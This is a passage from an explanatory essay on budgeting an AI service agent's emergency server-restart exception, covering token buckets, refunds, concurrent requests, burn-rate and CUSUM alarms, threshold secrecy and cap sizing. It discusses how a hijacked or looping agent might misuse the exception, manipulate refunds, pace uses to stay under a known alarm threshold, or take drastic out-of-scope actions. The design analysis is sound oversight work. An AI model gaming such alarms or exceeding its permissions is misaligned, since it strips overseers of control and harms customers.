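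- every route by which the agent can act passes through the issuer;
- the agent's starting permissions contain no forbidden combination;
- the labels for untrusted text, private data and outside channels are correct;
- permissions end with their leases, and the issuer can withdraw them within a known delay.

Parkinson and colleagues consider the first the most demanding, because a tool may have its own password that the issuer never sees. The service agent's budget would have the same gap if the agent could restart servers through a second control panel.

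The example's refill rate would also need changing for emergencies. At 5 units a minute, the budget gains 216,000 units in 30 days, enough to fill it 360 times, so it limits bursts but hardly limits the monthly total. Deducting more units for each repeated request is harder to apply to emergencies. A burst of requests may come from planted text or a loop, but a genuine crisis also produces one, and the request for the fifth data centre in the faulty update would use the most units. For the service agent, repetition is a better reason to notify a person than to deduct more units.

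### Refunds after a justified use

The owner can restore what an invocation used once someone has established that the emergency was real, rather than wait for the budget to refill over time. In the weekend crisis, an engineer who confirmed the first three invocations overnight would restore the budget in time for the other two.

Professional tennis has used this rule since 2006. A player who disputes an umpire's call can ask for a check by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that computes where the ball landed. *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis* (Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues, 2012) covers 35 men's tournaments, most of which allowed each player two challenges per set. A player lost a challenge only if Hawk-Eye upheld the call. The allowance reset each set, and unused challenges did not carry over.

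They derive when a challenge is worthwhile. Let q be the chance that it succeeds, S the value of reversing the call, and R the value of keeping a challenge for later. The player should challenge when q × S is greater than (1 − q) × R, or equivalently when:

q > R / (S + R)

If reversing the call raises the chance of winning the match by four percentage points and a challenge in reserve is worth one point, the player should challenge whenever q is above 20%. In the data, 38% of challenges succeeded. Players challenged somewhat too rarely, but Abramitzky and colleagues estimate that players still got 97% of the benefit of the best strategy.

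Refunds matter most when an emergency is small but certain. Suppose the service agent is sure that an exception would save 80 orders, and a unit kept in reserve is worth 100. Without refunds, the agent should keep the unit and lose the orders. If a refund is certain, it should use the exception, because it will get the unit back. When the agent is unsure, it has more to lose than a tennis player challenging a call, because a failed challenge loses only the challenge, while a mistaken restart also destroys orders. A 38% success rate can therefore be sensible in tennis but far too low for the agent.

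Refunds also remove the limit on total use. Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026 that lets players challenge the umpire's call on a pitch. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when it is wrong. The Associated Press (2026), in *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, counted 10,557 challenges over the regular season, or 4.35 per game across both teams, of which 54% succeeded. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, which covers games up to mid-June, shows that a team made three or more challenges in about a third of cases, including three cases in which it made nine. Some of these challenges came in extra innings, when a team that has run out gets a new one.

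If each use succeeds with probability p, an allowance of k failures lasts for k/(1 − p) uses on average. With a 54% success rate, an allowance of two failures lasts for about 4.3 uses. With a 90% success rate, an agent with a budget of three and no other refill would get an average of 30 uses. All of them need review, and even justified ones can interrupt customers, so an owner who offers refunds should also cap total uses, including refunded ones.

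The formula also shows that the number of invocations a budget allows depends heavily on the verdicts. Hawk-Eye needs 20 to 30 seconds, everyone accepts its answer as final, and the player cannot influence it. An engineer judging an emergency may have only the agent's account, and once the agent has restarted a server, nobody can inspect it to see whether it was frozen. If she approved 93% of invocations, the rate at which Claude Code users accepted permission prompts, a budget of three would allow about 43, whether or not the emergencies were real. Mohammadi lists manipulating refunds as one way a hijacked agent could attack a budget, but did not test refunds in the simulation.

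The monitoring system should save each server's condition before the first restart, somewhere the agent cannot write to. The charge should stand until someone has checked that evidence. If the evidence is missing or unclear, the agent gets no refund and the bucket refills at its ordinary rate.

### Requests at the same moment

All these rules require an up-to-date balance. Suppose one unit remains and two sub-agents request the exception at the same time. If the system checks the balance for both requests before deducting anything, it finds one unit each time and approves both. The agent then uses the exception twice with a budget for one use.

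The system can prevent this by checking the balance and reserving the charge in a single step, during which it handles no other request. When it then checks the second request, the balance is already zero. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer beneath AI agents, separates this kind of reservation from an advance check, which can reject a request that is too large but reserves nothing for one that fits.

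In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested agents that shared a spending limit. When the agents ran at the same time without a lock on the budget, they overspent in all 30 trials. Three versions with proper reservations or locks never overspent in 30 trials each. The faulty version failed only when the combined requests exceeded the limit, so an owner could test it with a generous budget and miss the error. Khan also found this fault in 11 entries of a catalogue of budget problems reported by developers.

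In Mohammadi's test, reserving and confirming a charge took 2.6 millionths of a second on one machine, although a system that must survive crashes or run on several machines needs longer. Mohammadi concludes that a budget agents can spend twice monitors their behaviour without controlling it.

After making a reservation, the system has to decide when to confirm the charge and when to cancel the reservation. In Wang's payment system, the charge becomes final when the agent receives a signed payment, because the agent could send that payment at any later time. The system cancels the reservation only if signing fails.

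When a connection drops, it is harder to decide whether to return the allowance, because an order to restart a server may have arrived even though no confirmation came back. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) uses the example of an incident agent limited to 20 changes to a live system. Under the paper's method, a change counts against the limit while its outcome is unknown, and the allowance is returned only on proof that nothing happened. Otherwise, an agent on a bad connection could restart servers repeatedly without using up its allowance.

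This caution is a particular problem for emergency budgets, because network failures cause both emergencies and missing confirmations. The service agent could use up its budget on orders that never arrived. Each server's record of when it last started would settle most of these cases, so the owner should make sure the budget system can read those records once the connection returns.

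## When should use of the exception raise an alarm?

Even an accurate budget doesn't block any invocations until it is used up, and by then the agent can't use the exception in the next real emergency. An alert threshold brings in a person earlier. Suppose the service agent has a cap of six invocations in any 30 days and gets stuck in a loop, invoking the exception again whenever the last one ends. It makes its third invocation after an hour and its sixth after two and a half hours. An alert on the third gives the engineer 90 minutes to read the log and switch the agent off before the budget is gone, while an alert on the fifth gives her 30 minutes.

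The owner can accept more false alarms from the alert than from the cap, because a needless alert takes some of an engineer's time, while a needless stop can leave forty servers frozen until she wakes up. Google's *How to alert on SLOs*, which concerns budgets for service failures, also advises against waiting until the budget is gone, because people need time to act.

Claude Code stops the agent and alerts the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic found that the checker blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If these errors were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 16 million actions, and an agent doing only harmless work would reach twenty blocks after about 5,000 actions. Agents often retry failed actions, so three false blocks in a row are probably more common than that. Using the same count to stop the agent and alert the user is reasonable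 when the user is at the keyboard and can restart the work, but it is less suitable for an outage at 3 a.m.

### Burn-rate alerts

Companies that run large online services have a standard way to warn that a budget is running down too fast. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of its workbook on site reliability, starts from a service level objective (SLO), such as a target that 99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days. The 0.1% of requests that may fail is the error budget. The burn rate is how fast failures use up that budget, relative to the rate that would use it up in exactly 30 days. At a burn rate of 2, the budget lasts 15 days. Salim and colleagues' access-control scheme similarly compares the remaining budget with the remaining time.

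Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* gives the formula for the threshold:

burn-rate threshold = (hours in the budget period × share of budget used) / hours in the alert window

If an alert should fire when 2% of a 30-day budget is used in one hour, its threshold is 14.4 times the rate that would use up the budget in exactly 30 days (720 hours × 0.02 = 14.4). Google recommends four such alerts as a starting point. The two fastest page an engineer, and the other two open a ticket for the next working day.

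| Long window | Short window | Share of budget used | Burn-rate threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% | 14.4 | Page |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | 6 | Page |
| 1 day | 2 hours | 10% | 3 | Ticket |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 10% | 1 | Ticket |

An alert fires only if the burn rate exceeds the threshold over both its long and short windows. The long window shows that the failures have used a significant part of the budget, and the short one shows that they are still happening. With the long window alone, an alert could continue for an hour after the fault ended.

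Several thresholds are necessary because any single one misses slower losses. In Google's example, an alert set at a burn rate of 36 never fires at a rate of 35, even though that rate uses the whole month's budget in 20.5 hours. Google also advises against requiring a fault to persist before the alert fires. If a service fails completely for five minutes in every ten, an alert that waits for ten minutes of continuous failure never fires, although each failure uses almost 12% of the month's budget. An agent that paused between uses of the exception could likewise avoid triggering such an alert.

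These alerts work well for a service with millions of requests, where one failure hardly changes the rate. But the service agent has a budget of only six invocations, so each one uses a sixth of it. Over one hour that is a burn rate of 720 × 1/6 = 120, more than eight times the paging threshold. Over the three longer windows the rates are 20, 5 and about 1.7, so a single genuine emergency sets off all four alerts. A single invocation would trigger a page unless the budget exceeded fifty.

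Google describes the same problem in a service that receives ten requests an hour, where one failed request produces a burn rate of 1,000. Its suggestions include generating artificial traffic and monitoring several small services together. Artificial emergencies would not help the owner, because she wants to know how often the agent invokes the exception without prompting. Monitoring many agents together gives steadier numbers, but it can hide one agent that misbehaves. Google similarly warns that when small services are monitored as a group, one may fail completely without anyone noticing.

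The owner can still have a ticket for every invocation, but an alarm should indicate that the agent is using the exception unusually often.

### Alarms for rare events

Manufacturers had a similar problem when defects became rare. Traditional control charts raise an alarm when a measurement is more than three standard deviations from its average. *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring* explains that, for rare events, these charts can have meaningless limits, raise more false alarms and fail to detect improvement.

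The service agent's numbers show all three faults. If genuine emergencies arrive independently, weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution with an average of μ = 2 × 7/30, or about 0.47, and a standard deviation of √μ, or about 0.68. The limits are then −1.6 and 2.5. No count can fall below the lower limit, so the chart can't register an improvement. The upper limit raises an alarm at three or more invocations in a week, which has a probability of:

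P(3 or more) = 1 − e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2) ≈ 1.2%

This is about nine times the 0.135% that the three-standard-deviation rule gives for a bell-shaped distribution. It may still be acceptable, because an agent that responds only to genuine emergencies sets off the alarm in about one week in 83, or once every 19 months.

If the agent's use triples to an average of six invocations in 30 days, the weekly average rises to 1.4 and the weekly chance of an alarm rises to 16.7%, so the owner waits six weeks on average for an alarm. By then the agent has made about eight invocations, only three of them likely to be genuine. The cap would not reliably catch the increase either, because about 60% of 30-day periods would contain six invocations or fewer.

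Calendar weeks, like calendar months, can split a burst of invocations between two periods. A rolling count that raises an alarm at three invocations in any seven days detects the tripled use in about 25 days, but it raises a false alarm about every 250 days instead of every 580.

An alarm can also be based on the time between invocations. *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures*, a paper on anaesthesia care, recommends charts that count the cases between one failure and the next. These charts do not restart each month, so they may reveal a change sooner. The service agent's genuine emergencies are 15 days apart on average, and an alarm for any gap shorter than one day would go off falsely about once every 250 days. It would take about 33 days to detect tripled use, which is slower than the rolling count, because it uses only the latest gap.

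A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart keeps more of the history. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, which applied the method to the condition of newborn babies, traces it to Page in 1954. For the service agent, each invocation adds 1 to a score, which falls steadily between invocations and stops at zero:

new score = max(0, old score − k × days since the last invocation) + 1

The daily reduction k depends on the normal rate of invocations, λ₀, and the increased rate the owner wants to detect, λ₁:

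k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁/λ₀)

If two invocations per 30 days is normal and six is the increase to be detected, k is about 0.12, so the score falls by 1 roughly every eight days. Suppose the owner sets the alarm at a score of 3. An agent that invokes the exception every four days never makes three invocations in seven days, but its score after each invocation is 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and then 3.1, so the alarm fires 16 days after the first invocation.

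The score equals the number of units missing from a token bucket that holds three and refills by 0.12 a day. A system that already maintains a token bucket can therefore run a second, slower one purely as an alarm.

| Alarm rule | Average days between false alarms | Average days to detect tripled use | Invocations by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in a calendar week | 580 | 42 | 8 |
| Three in any seven days | 250 | 25 | 5 |
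| Gap of less than one day | 250 | 33 | 7 |
| Cumulative score of 3 | 580 | 32 | 6 |

The cumulative score raises no more false alarms than the weekly count and detects the change ten days sooner. Its advantage is greatest for small, lasting changes. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) examined escalator faults and repairs. Its cumulative chart had enough evidence for an alarm by the 16th observation, while a chart that tested each observation separately never raised one, even at a much more sensitive setting. In a runaway loop, however, the gap rule fires after 30 minutes, the rolling count after an hour and the cumulative score after 90 minutes, so an owner who worries mainly about loops should prefer the simpler rules.

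All these figures depend on the owner knowing the normal rate. If genuine emergencies actually average three in 30 days, the weekly count raises a false alarm every 29 weeks instead of every 83. *CGR-CUSUM* (Gomon, Putter and colleagues, 2022) makes a related criticism of cumulative charts, which usually require the user to specify the expected increase in advance and can raise false alarms if that guess is wrong. Genuine emergencies also come in clusters. The faulty update that reached five data centres in one weekend would have set off the rolling count, although few engineers would object to an alarm then.

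### What Cloudflare's count can reveal

The internet company Cloudflare counts how often people override its AI code reviewers, so in this case people rather than agents hold the emergency power. The agents review proposed code changes, called merge requests, and can block them. An engineer can force an approval, whatever the agents found, by writing "break glass" in a comment. According to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), engineers did this 288 times across 48,095 merge requests (0.6%) in the first 30 days.

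The low rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the reviewer was usually right. Engineers seldom need to override the reviewer because it seldom blocks them. Cloudflare deliberately biased it towards approval, so it doesn't block an otherwise clean change over a single warning.

Cloudflare's post does not report any patterns in the overrides. sysdesign-wiki's *Break-glass escape hatch*, a summary of the post, mentions clusters during outages at AI providers, repeated false findings and engineers who override unusually often, but these are better read as suggestions for what to look for. It matters who overrides, because 288 overrides by one engineer would call for a different response than one each by 288 engineers.

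Cloudflare has enough events to detect such differences. If overrides were independent, a monthly average of 288 would have a standard deviation of 17, so a 20% rise would stand out. The service agent averages two invocations a month, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so a month with four would be unremarkable. Reading its individual logs is more informative than looking for trends.

### Too many alarms

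Intensive care nurses who think more of their alarms need no action also report more alarm fatigue. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* measured this fatigue with a questionnaire. Nurses who estimated that fewer than 30% of alarms needed no action had an average fatigue score of 27.6. The average was 31.2 for those who estimated 30% to 50%, and 35.4 for those who estimated more than 70%. A survey at one point in time can't establish the cause, since fatigue may also lead nurses to judge more alarms unnecessary.

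*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before receiving a manual on alarm management and to 46.9% afterwards. The manual helped, but nurses still responded ineffectively to more than half of the alarms, for example by silencing them without investigating, responding late or ignoring them.

An owner with many agents can end up in the worst of those ranges even with a rule that looks strict. Suppose she has a hundred service agents, two of which have tripled their use of the exception, and she applies the weekly count to each. The 98 normal agents produce about 1.2 false alarms a week, and the other two together produce about 0.33 true ones. About 78% of alarms are therefore false, even though each normal agent raises one only every 19 months on average.

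Handling one or two alarms a week is far easier than handling a ward full of monitors, so the nurses' scores do not apply directly to engineers. But an engineer who finds nothing wrong in four alarms out of five has reason to read the next one less carefully. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which suggests that software engineers can also become less careful. Deliberately flooding reviewers with alarms would make the problem worse.

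The owner can reduce interruptions without making the rule less sensitive. If one network fault causes forty agents to invoke the exception, the system should send a single notification that lists all forty. Google recommends similar suppression when one event sets off several burn-rate alerts. The owner can also reserve pages for bursts that could use up the budget overnight, and have the system file tickets for slow increases.

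### Should the agent know the threshold?

When a threshold is published, those subject to it can stay just on the safe side. A Spanish tax unit monitors firms that report more than €6 million in revenue, and Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found that firms clustered just below that figure to avoid stricter enforcement. *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) predicts the same kind of clustering in theory. If a tax authority audits every profit report below a cutoff, firms with higher profits report exactly the cutoff.

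An agent that knew the rolling-count rule could invoke the exception twice a week indefinitely, which is more than eight times in 30 days, and only the cap would restrain it. The cumulative score falls by 0.12 a day, so even an agent that knows the rule can average at most 3.6 invocations per 30 days over the long run without raising an alarm. The cumulative score is therefore the better choice for an owner who doubts that she can keep a threshold secret.

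Secrecy also has a drawback, which economists have studied in bank stress tests. The US Federal Reserve uses models to estimate whether large banks could survive a severe recession. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) presents a theory in which banks that know the model invest in assets whose risks it underestimates. Secrecy may instead lead banks to avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing the test. A regulator can counter that fear by making a secret test easier to pass, though some disclosure may still be best.

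The Federal Reserve has become more open about its stress tests. Campbell (*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026) reports that it voted 6–1 in September 2026 to invite comments on its models and scenarios each year. Barr (*Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, 2025) had opposed the plan as a Federal Reserve governor, predicting that banks would game the test and that it would offer "illusory comfort". It is too early to tell whether Barr was right.

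Keeping a cap secret would have the drawback that Leitner and Williams describe. An agent that did not know how many invocations remained might hold back in a genuine emergency or use its last one on a minor fault. An alert threshold affects the agent's planning much less, because crossing it only prompts an engineer to check the log. The owner can therefore show the agent its remaining budget but keep the alert threshold secret, outside any configuration file the agent can read.

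She may want to disclose a little more. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a summary by Leitner and Williams, describes partial disclosure, in which the regulator tells a bank only when the regulator's model rates an asset especially highly. She could similarly assure the service agent that a single invocation with a valid trigger never raises an alarm. The agent would then have no reason to avoid the exception when forty servers freeze, and it would not learn how many more invocations it could make unnoticed.

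## How large should the budget be?

The owner has so far allowed the service agent six invocations in 30 days, three times its expected need. Justifying a budget like that takes three separate calculations: how many genuine emergencies to expect, how much harm the owner could bear if the agent misused every invocation, and how many invocations people can review. All the rates and costs used here for the service agent are illustrative.

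### How many emergencies to expect

A cap equal to the average need would often be too low. If emergencies arrive independently at an average of two per 30 days, the agent needs more than two invocations in about 32% of periods. It needs more than five in about 1.7%, more than six in 0.45% and more than seven in 0.11%. No cap is certain to be enough, so the owner has to weigh the harm from refusing an invocation in a genuine emergency against the risk that a higher cap allows more misuse.

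Suppose a refusal costs 200,000 dollars, because the agent is back to five restarts an hour until an engineer takes over. Each extra slot, meaning room for one more invocation in the period, adds 1,000 dollars of expected misuse. That would be the figure if the agent had a 5% chance of using the slot to restart forty healthy servers, destroying 800 orders worth 25 dollars each. A new slot prevents a refusal only when emergencies outnumber the existing slots, so it is worth adding while:

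P(more emergencies than existing slots) × 200,000 > 1,000

The probability that the agent needs a given slot in a period must therefore exceed 0.5% to justify including it. The agent needs a sixth slot in 1.7% of periods and a seventh in only 0.45%, so the cap is six.

Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order papers before knowing how many customers will come. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, give the standard solution as a critical fractile:

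q = cᵤ / (cᵤ + cₒ)

Here cᵤ is the cost of each unit short and cₒ is the cost of each extra unit. The best stock is the smallest that covers demand with probability at least q. A missing slot costs the owner $200,000 but prevents $1,000 of misuse, so cᵤ is $199,000. An extra slot costs $1,000 in misuse, so cₒ is $1,000 and q is 199,000/200,000, or 99.5%.

The costs are guesses, but large errors in them change the cap little. If a refusal cost only $20,000, the threshold would rise tenfold to 5%, but the cap would fall only from six to five.

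The calculation treats each 30-day period separately, as a calendar-month cap does. A rolling cap is stricter. The Erlang formula, which telephone engineers use to calculate how often callers find every line busy, gives a refusal rate of 1.2% for independent emergencies under a rolling cap of six, compared with 0.3% for separate periods. The same costs would justify a rolling cap of eight.

### When emergencies cluster

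A more serious problem is the assumption that emergencies are independent. *Annual Interruption Rate as a KPI, its measurement and comparison* (2019) rejects this assumption for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where one outage or broken network switch can cause many failures at once, so failure counts vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) reports that incidents with the same or similar causes often recur within a short period. In one category, they recurred 11 times in 15 days.

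A geometric distribution is a simple model of clustered emergencies. With the same average of two, the chance of needing more than k invocations is (2/3)^(k+1), and the variance is 6 instead of 2. Periods with no emergencies and periods with many both become more common.

| Cap | Falls short if emergencies are independent | Falls short if they cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 30% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 8.8% |
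| 6 | 0.45% | 5.9% |
| 7 | 0.11% | 3.9% |
| 12 | under 0.001% | 0.51% |
| 13 | under 0.001% | 0.34% |

A cap of six is now too low in about one month in 17. The same cost rule now sets the cap at 13, more than double, although the average has not changed. Mathijsen and Janssen (2015), in *Robust heavy-traffic approximations for service systems facing overdispersed demand*, likewise warn that service systems in general end up with too little capacity if their planners assume Poisson demand.

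An owner who doesn't know whether emergencies cluster or occur independently can compare the cost of each mistake. If they cluster, a cap of six costs about 41,000 dollars per period in refusals and expected misuse, while a cap of 13 costs 15,000. If they are independent, the cap of six costs about 7,200 and the cap of 13 costs 13,000. Wrongly assuming independence is therefore the more expensive mistake at these prices, though that could change if misuse cost much more.

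The rule can also set the capacity of a token bucket. A bucket with a capacity of three was too small for the weekend crisis in five data centres. Two more units of capacity would each save 200,000 dollars in such a weekend and cost 1,000 dollars per period in expected misuse. They are worth adding if the crisis happens more often than once in 200 periods, or about 16 years.

### How much harm the owner can bear

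Expected misuse is an average, and an owner who could survive the average might not survive a hijacked agent that misuses every slot. The second calculation ignores how likely that is:

largest cap = tolerable loss / worst loss per invocation

If the owner can bear a loss of 100,000 dollars in 30 days, and one invocation can destroy at most 20,000 dollars' worth of orders, the cap is five invocations in that period. The 20,000-dollar figure assumes that each exception is limited to restarting forty servers. An agent free to restart four hundred could lose 200,000 dollars in one invocation, so its cap would be zero.

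The division is less simple when the budget uses estimated charges instead of worst cases. Mohammadi warns that a tolerance for loss does not directly define a budget of charges. The simulation charged each agent's purchases to the budget at the 95th percentile of their possible loss, a level that the true loss exceeds only one time in twenty. Most losses were smaller than the charge, so a budget equal to the tolerance led to average losses of only 48% of the tolerance. But doubling that budget led to overspending in up to a third of runs.

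An owner who is unsure of the correct charges should err on the high side, because charges that are too low do harm that is harder to notice. When Mohammadi halved the correct charges, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs, yet the accounts still balanced. When the charges were four times too high, the agents completed only 5% of the value they proposed, which is easy to notice.

Percentiles can also miss rare disasters. Suppose each invocation has a 4% chance of destroying 8,000 orders and otherwise destroys none. The 95th-percentile loss is zero, so an invocation uses none of the budget, yet ten independent invocations have a 34% chance of at least one disaster. Mohammadi mentions an alternative measure, expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Here it is 6,400 orders per invocation.

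The owner also can't simply copy the budget from somebody else's agent. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) prices each action an agent proposes and deducts the price from a reserve. Under the same rules, the reserve needed to let through half of the agents' authority to act varied 22-fold, from 289 to 6,457 units, across four settings (database changes, customer refunds, and retail and airline bookings).

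### How many uses people can review

Google's *Being On-Call* estimates that one incident takes an engineer six hours on average, including finding the cause, repairing the fault, writing a report and fixing bugs. Google therefore allows at most two incidents in a 12-hour shift. An engineer working at that limit would have no time for anything else, so a monthly cap on invocations should depend on the hours she can spare. If she can spare 48 hours in 30 days, she can review eight invocations at six hours each.

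She may be able to handle more invocations when several have the same root cause. Google counts all events with the same root cause as one incident, which needs only one report. Five invocations for one faulty update might therefore take little more than six hours in total, although she would still have to check that the agent restarted the right servers in each data centre. Thirteen unrelated invocations, at six hours each, would take 78 hours.

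### When the limits conflict

The service agent needs six slots if emergencies are independent and 13 if they cluster. The harm calculation allows five and the review calculation allows eight. The budget has to start at five, the lowest figure, because spare review hours can't make up for the owner's losses. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) similarly proposes limiting coding agents' autonomy to what the budgets for money, risk and human attention all permit, though it presents this as a hypothesis to test.

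With a cap of five, the agent will run short of exceptions in 1.7% of periods, or 8.8% if emergencies cluster. The owner can accept that or reduce the harm one invocation can do, which is why the cap was set so low.

Halving the number of servers each exception covers doesn't help much. An agent facing forty frozen servers would then invoke the exception twice, so it would need twice as many slots, and the worst total loss would stay the same. A better approach is to reduce the harm from a wrong diagnosis without reducing what the agent can do after a right one. For example, a program outside the agent's control could allow ten restarts, check whether fewer customer requests are failing, and only then allow the next ten. If the real fault is in the database, the restarts won't reduce the failures, and the agent will have to stop after destroying 200 orders instead of 800.

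The worst loss per invocation falls to $5,000, so the harm calculation now allows 20 invocations. The expected loss from misuse per slot also falls, from $1,000 to $250, so further slots are worth adding until the chance of needing the next one drops to 0.125%.

| Form of the exception | Needed if independent | Needed if clustered | Harm limit | Review limit | Resulting cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
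| Forty restarts at once | 6 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Ten restarts, then a check | 7 | 16 | 20 | 8 | 7 or 8 |

Review is now the tighter constraint if emergencies cluster, and the owner can ease it by adding engineering hours or reviewing related invocations together. A drawback of the check is that some services recover only when most of their servers are back, so ten restarts may show no improvement even when the diagnosis is right.

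### Attempts within one invocation

The owner can also limit how many times the agent retries a repair during one invocation. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) derives such a limit from the owner's tolerance for an escape, which is an effect outside the agent's permissions. Deleting a customer database would be an escape for the service agent, even under the emergency exception.

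Bouke models a task as a series of attempts. Each attempt may complete the task as authorised, with probability s, or end in a safe stop (g), an escape (e) or a shutdown by an outside monitor (d). Otherwise the agent tries again. If h is the sum of these four probabilities, the chance of an escape within K attempts is:

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

For a tolerance ε below e/h, the largest budget that keeps the chance within the tolerance is:

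K_max = ⌊ ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h) ⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With unlimited attempts, the chance of an escape is e/h, so if the tolerance is at least e/h, no number of retries can raise the chance above the tolerance.

Suppose there is no monitor, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a 5% chance of a safe stop and a 0.2% chance of an escape. Then h is 0.152, and a tolerance of 1% allows eight attempts. If the agent cannot complete the repair with the permissions it has, s is zero and the limit falls to five. Six of the 22 incidents Bouke audited involved such tasks.

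K counts attempts within one run of a task, not emergencies. Eight attempts in one invocation carry an escape risk of about 0.96%. If the agent makes six such invocations in 30 days and they are independent, the chance of at least one escape is about 5.6%. To keep the monthly chance at 1%, each invocation's risk would have to be below 0.17%, and even a single attempt exceeds that. No retry budget can meet the target, so the owner would have to lower e.

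Bouke writes e as the product of the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and the chance that the environment lets it succeed, so halving either one halves e. The environment allowed the out-of-scope effect in 20 of the 22 incidents, so tightening permissions may be the more practical place to start.

The bound holds only if the probabilities stay constant from one attempt to the next and do not depend on K. They may well change, because an agent that has failed five times may try something more drastic, and one that knows its last attempt is near may take a risk it would otherwise avoid. The owner can still estimate the risk under the budget she has tested, but she can't apply that estimate to a different budget without knowing how the agent reacts to it. None of the 102 agent-safety evaluations in Bouke's audit reported everything needed to estimate these probabilities.

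### Estimating the rate from few emergencies

The demand calculation assumed that the owner knows the average rate of emergencies, but the owner of a new service may not have seen any. If none occur in the first 90 days, the observed rate is zero, which would imply a budget of zero even though emergencies are still possible.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, examine how to estimate medical risks when no events have been observed. A common shortcut is the rule of three: after n independent trials without an event, 3/n is an approximate upper 95% confidence bound on its probability. The same reasoning applies to rates, so three 30-day periods without an emergency give an upper 95% bound of about one emergency per period.

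The bound doesn't take into account what the owner knows from other sources. In one of Winkler and colleagues' examples, none of 167 patients reacts badly to a new X-ray contrast agent, so the rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%. But doctors know that the old one caused reactions in 0.15% of patients. An analysis that starts from this knowledge gives an estimated risk of 0.022% for the new one, with an upper bound of 0.11%.

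For a rate of emergencies, a convenient way to include such knowledge is a gamma prior, a distribution over possible rates set before the data come in. It has two numbers that work like past experience: a emergencies in b periods. After x further emergencies in t periods, the estimated rate is:

(a + x) / (b + t)

Suppose similar services average two emergencies per 30 days, and the owner gives this average the weight of one 30-day period, so a is 2 and b is 1. After three periods with no emergencies, her estimate is (2 + 0)/(1 + 3) = 0.5 emergencies per period. If she treated that rate as certain, the original cost rule would give a cap of three. Allowing for the remaining uncertainty about the rate raises the cap to four.

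Uncertainty about the rate has the same mathematical effect as clustering. Mathijsen and Janssen use the fact that a Poisson count whose rate follows a gamma distribution has a negative binomial distribution. If the gamma distribution's shape is 1, this is the geometric distribution that gave a cap of 13. An owner could need that cap either because her emergencies cluster or because she knows only that the rate averages about two. In the second case, she should lower the cap as she gathers evidence about the rate.

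Priors meant to contain no information give different estimates when no emergencies have occurred, so using one still requires a choice. After three periods without an emergency, and with b = 0, a prior with a = 1 gives 0.33 emergencies per period, and one with a = 0.5 gives half that. Winkler and colleagues find the same sensitivity when estimating probabilities, and they prefer a prior openly based on what people know.

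They also warn against using a cautious upper bound in a later decision. Smith's newborn daughter was the first to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was 5.3% using their best estimate of the false-positive rate, but 1.8% using the rule of three's high bound, which made the disorder look less likely.

The same could happen with an emergency budget. After one month without emergencies, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three emergencies per period, and the cost rule turns that into a cap of eight. The owner would then give a service with no recorded emergencies more room for misuse than one known to average two.

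### Why past use is a biased guide

Once the agent has been running for a while, its log gives some evidence of the rate, but the cap hides any need above it. If the agent used all six invocations last month, the owner doesn't know whether it needed six or ten. Shops have the same problem, because sales records don't show how many customers left after the shelf was empty. Kumar and Mouchtaki show that when past stock never went above a fixed level, more records of the same kind cannot resolve the uncertainty about demand above that level.

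A few periods with generous stock help a lot. Kumar and Mouchtaki measure a stocking method by its worst-case regret, the largest expected extra cost compared with the decisions of someone who knows the true demand pattern. For a standard method with 50 past observations, replacing one restricted observation with an unrestricted one cut this regret by about 23.5%, and replacing five cut it by about 61%.

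The owner could therefore run occasional trial weeks with a cap of 13 while keeping the check after every ten restarts. Even if the agent misused all 13 invocations, she would lose $65,000, which is less than the $100,000 she can tolerate.

Whoever sets the budget may not need many trials, because the budget system can record every request it refuses, while a shopkeeper often can't count the sales lost when stock runs out. *On the Hardness of Inventory Management with Censored Demand Data* (Lugosi, Markakis and Neu, 2017) reviews models in which sellers should stock extra to learn about demand. Later work found the gain small and recommended measuring lost sales instead. Engineers can review the refused requests later and judge which were genuine. The monitoring system should also log every time the trigger condition is met, since an agent that knows its budget is empty may not ask.

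Unjustified invocations bias the log in the other direction. Suppose it shows 18 uses in 90 days and engineers judge only six of them genuine. The genuine rate of two per 30-day period supports a cap of six. The raw rate of six per period would support a cap of 13 even without clustering, so misuse would give the agent room for more misuse. Mistaken reviews have a similar but milder effect. If engineers wrongly accepted three of the 12 unjustified uses, the estimated rate would be three per period and the cap would be eight.

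### Revising the budget

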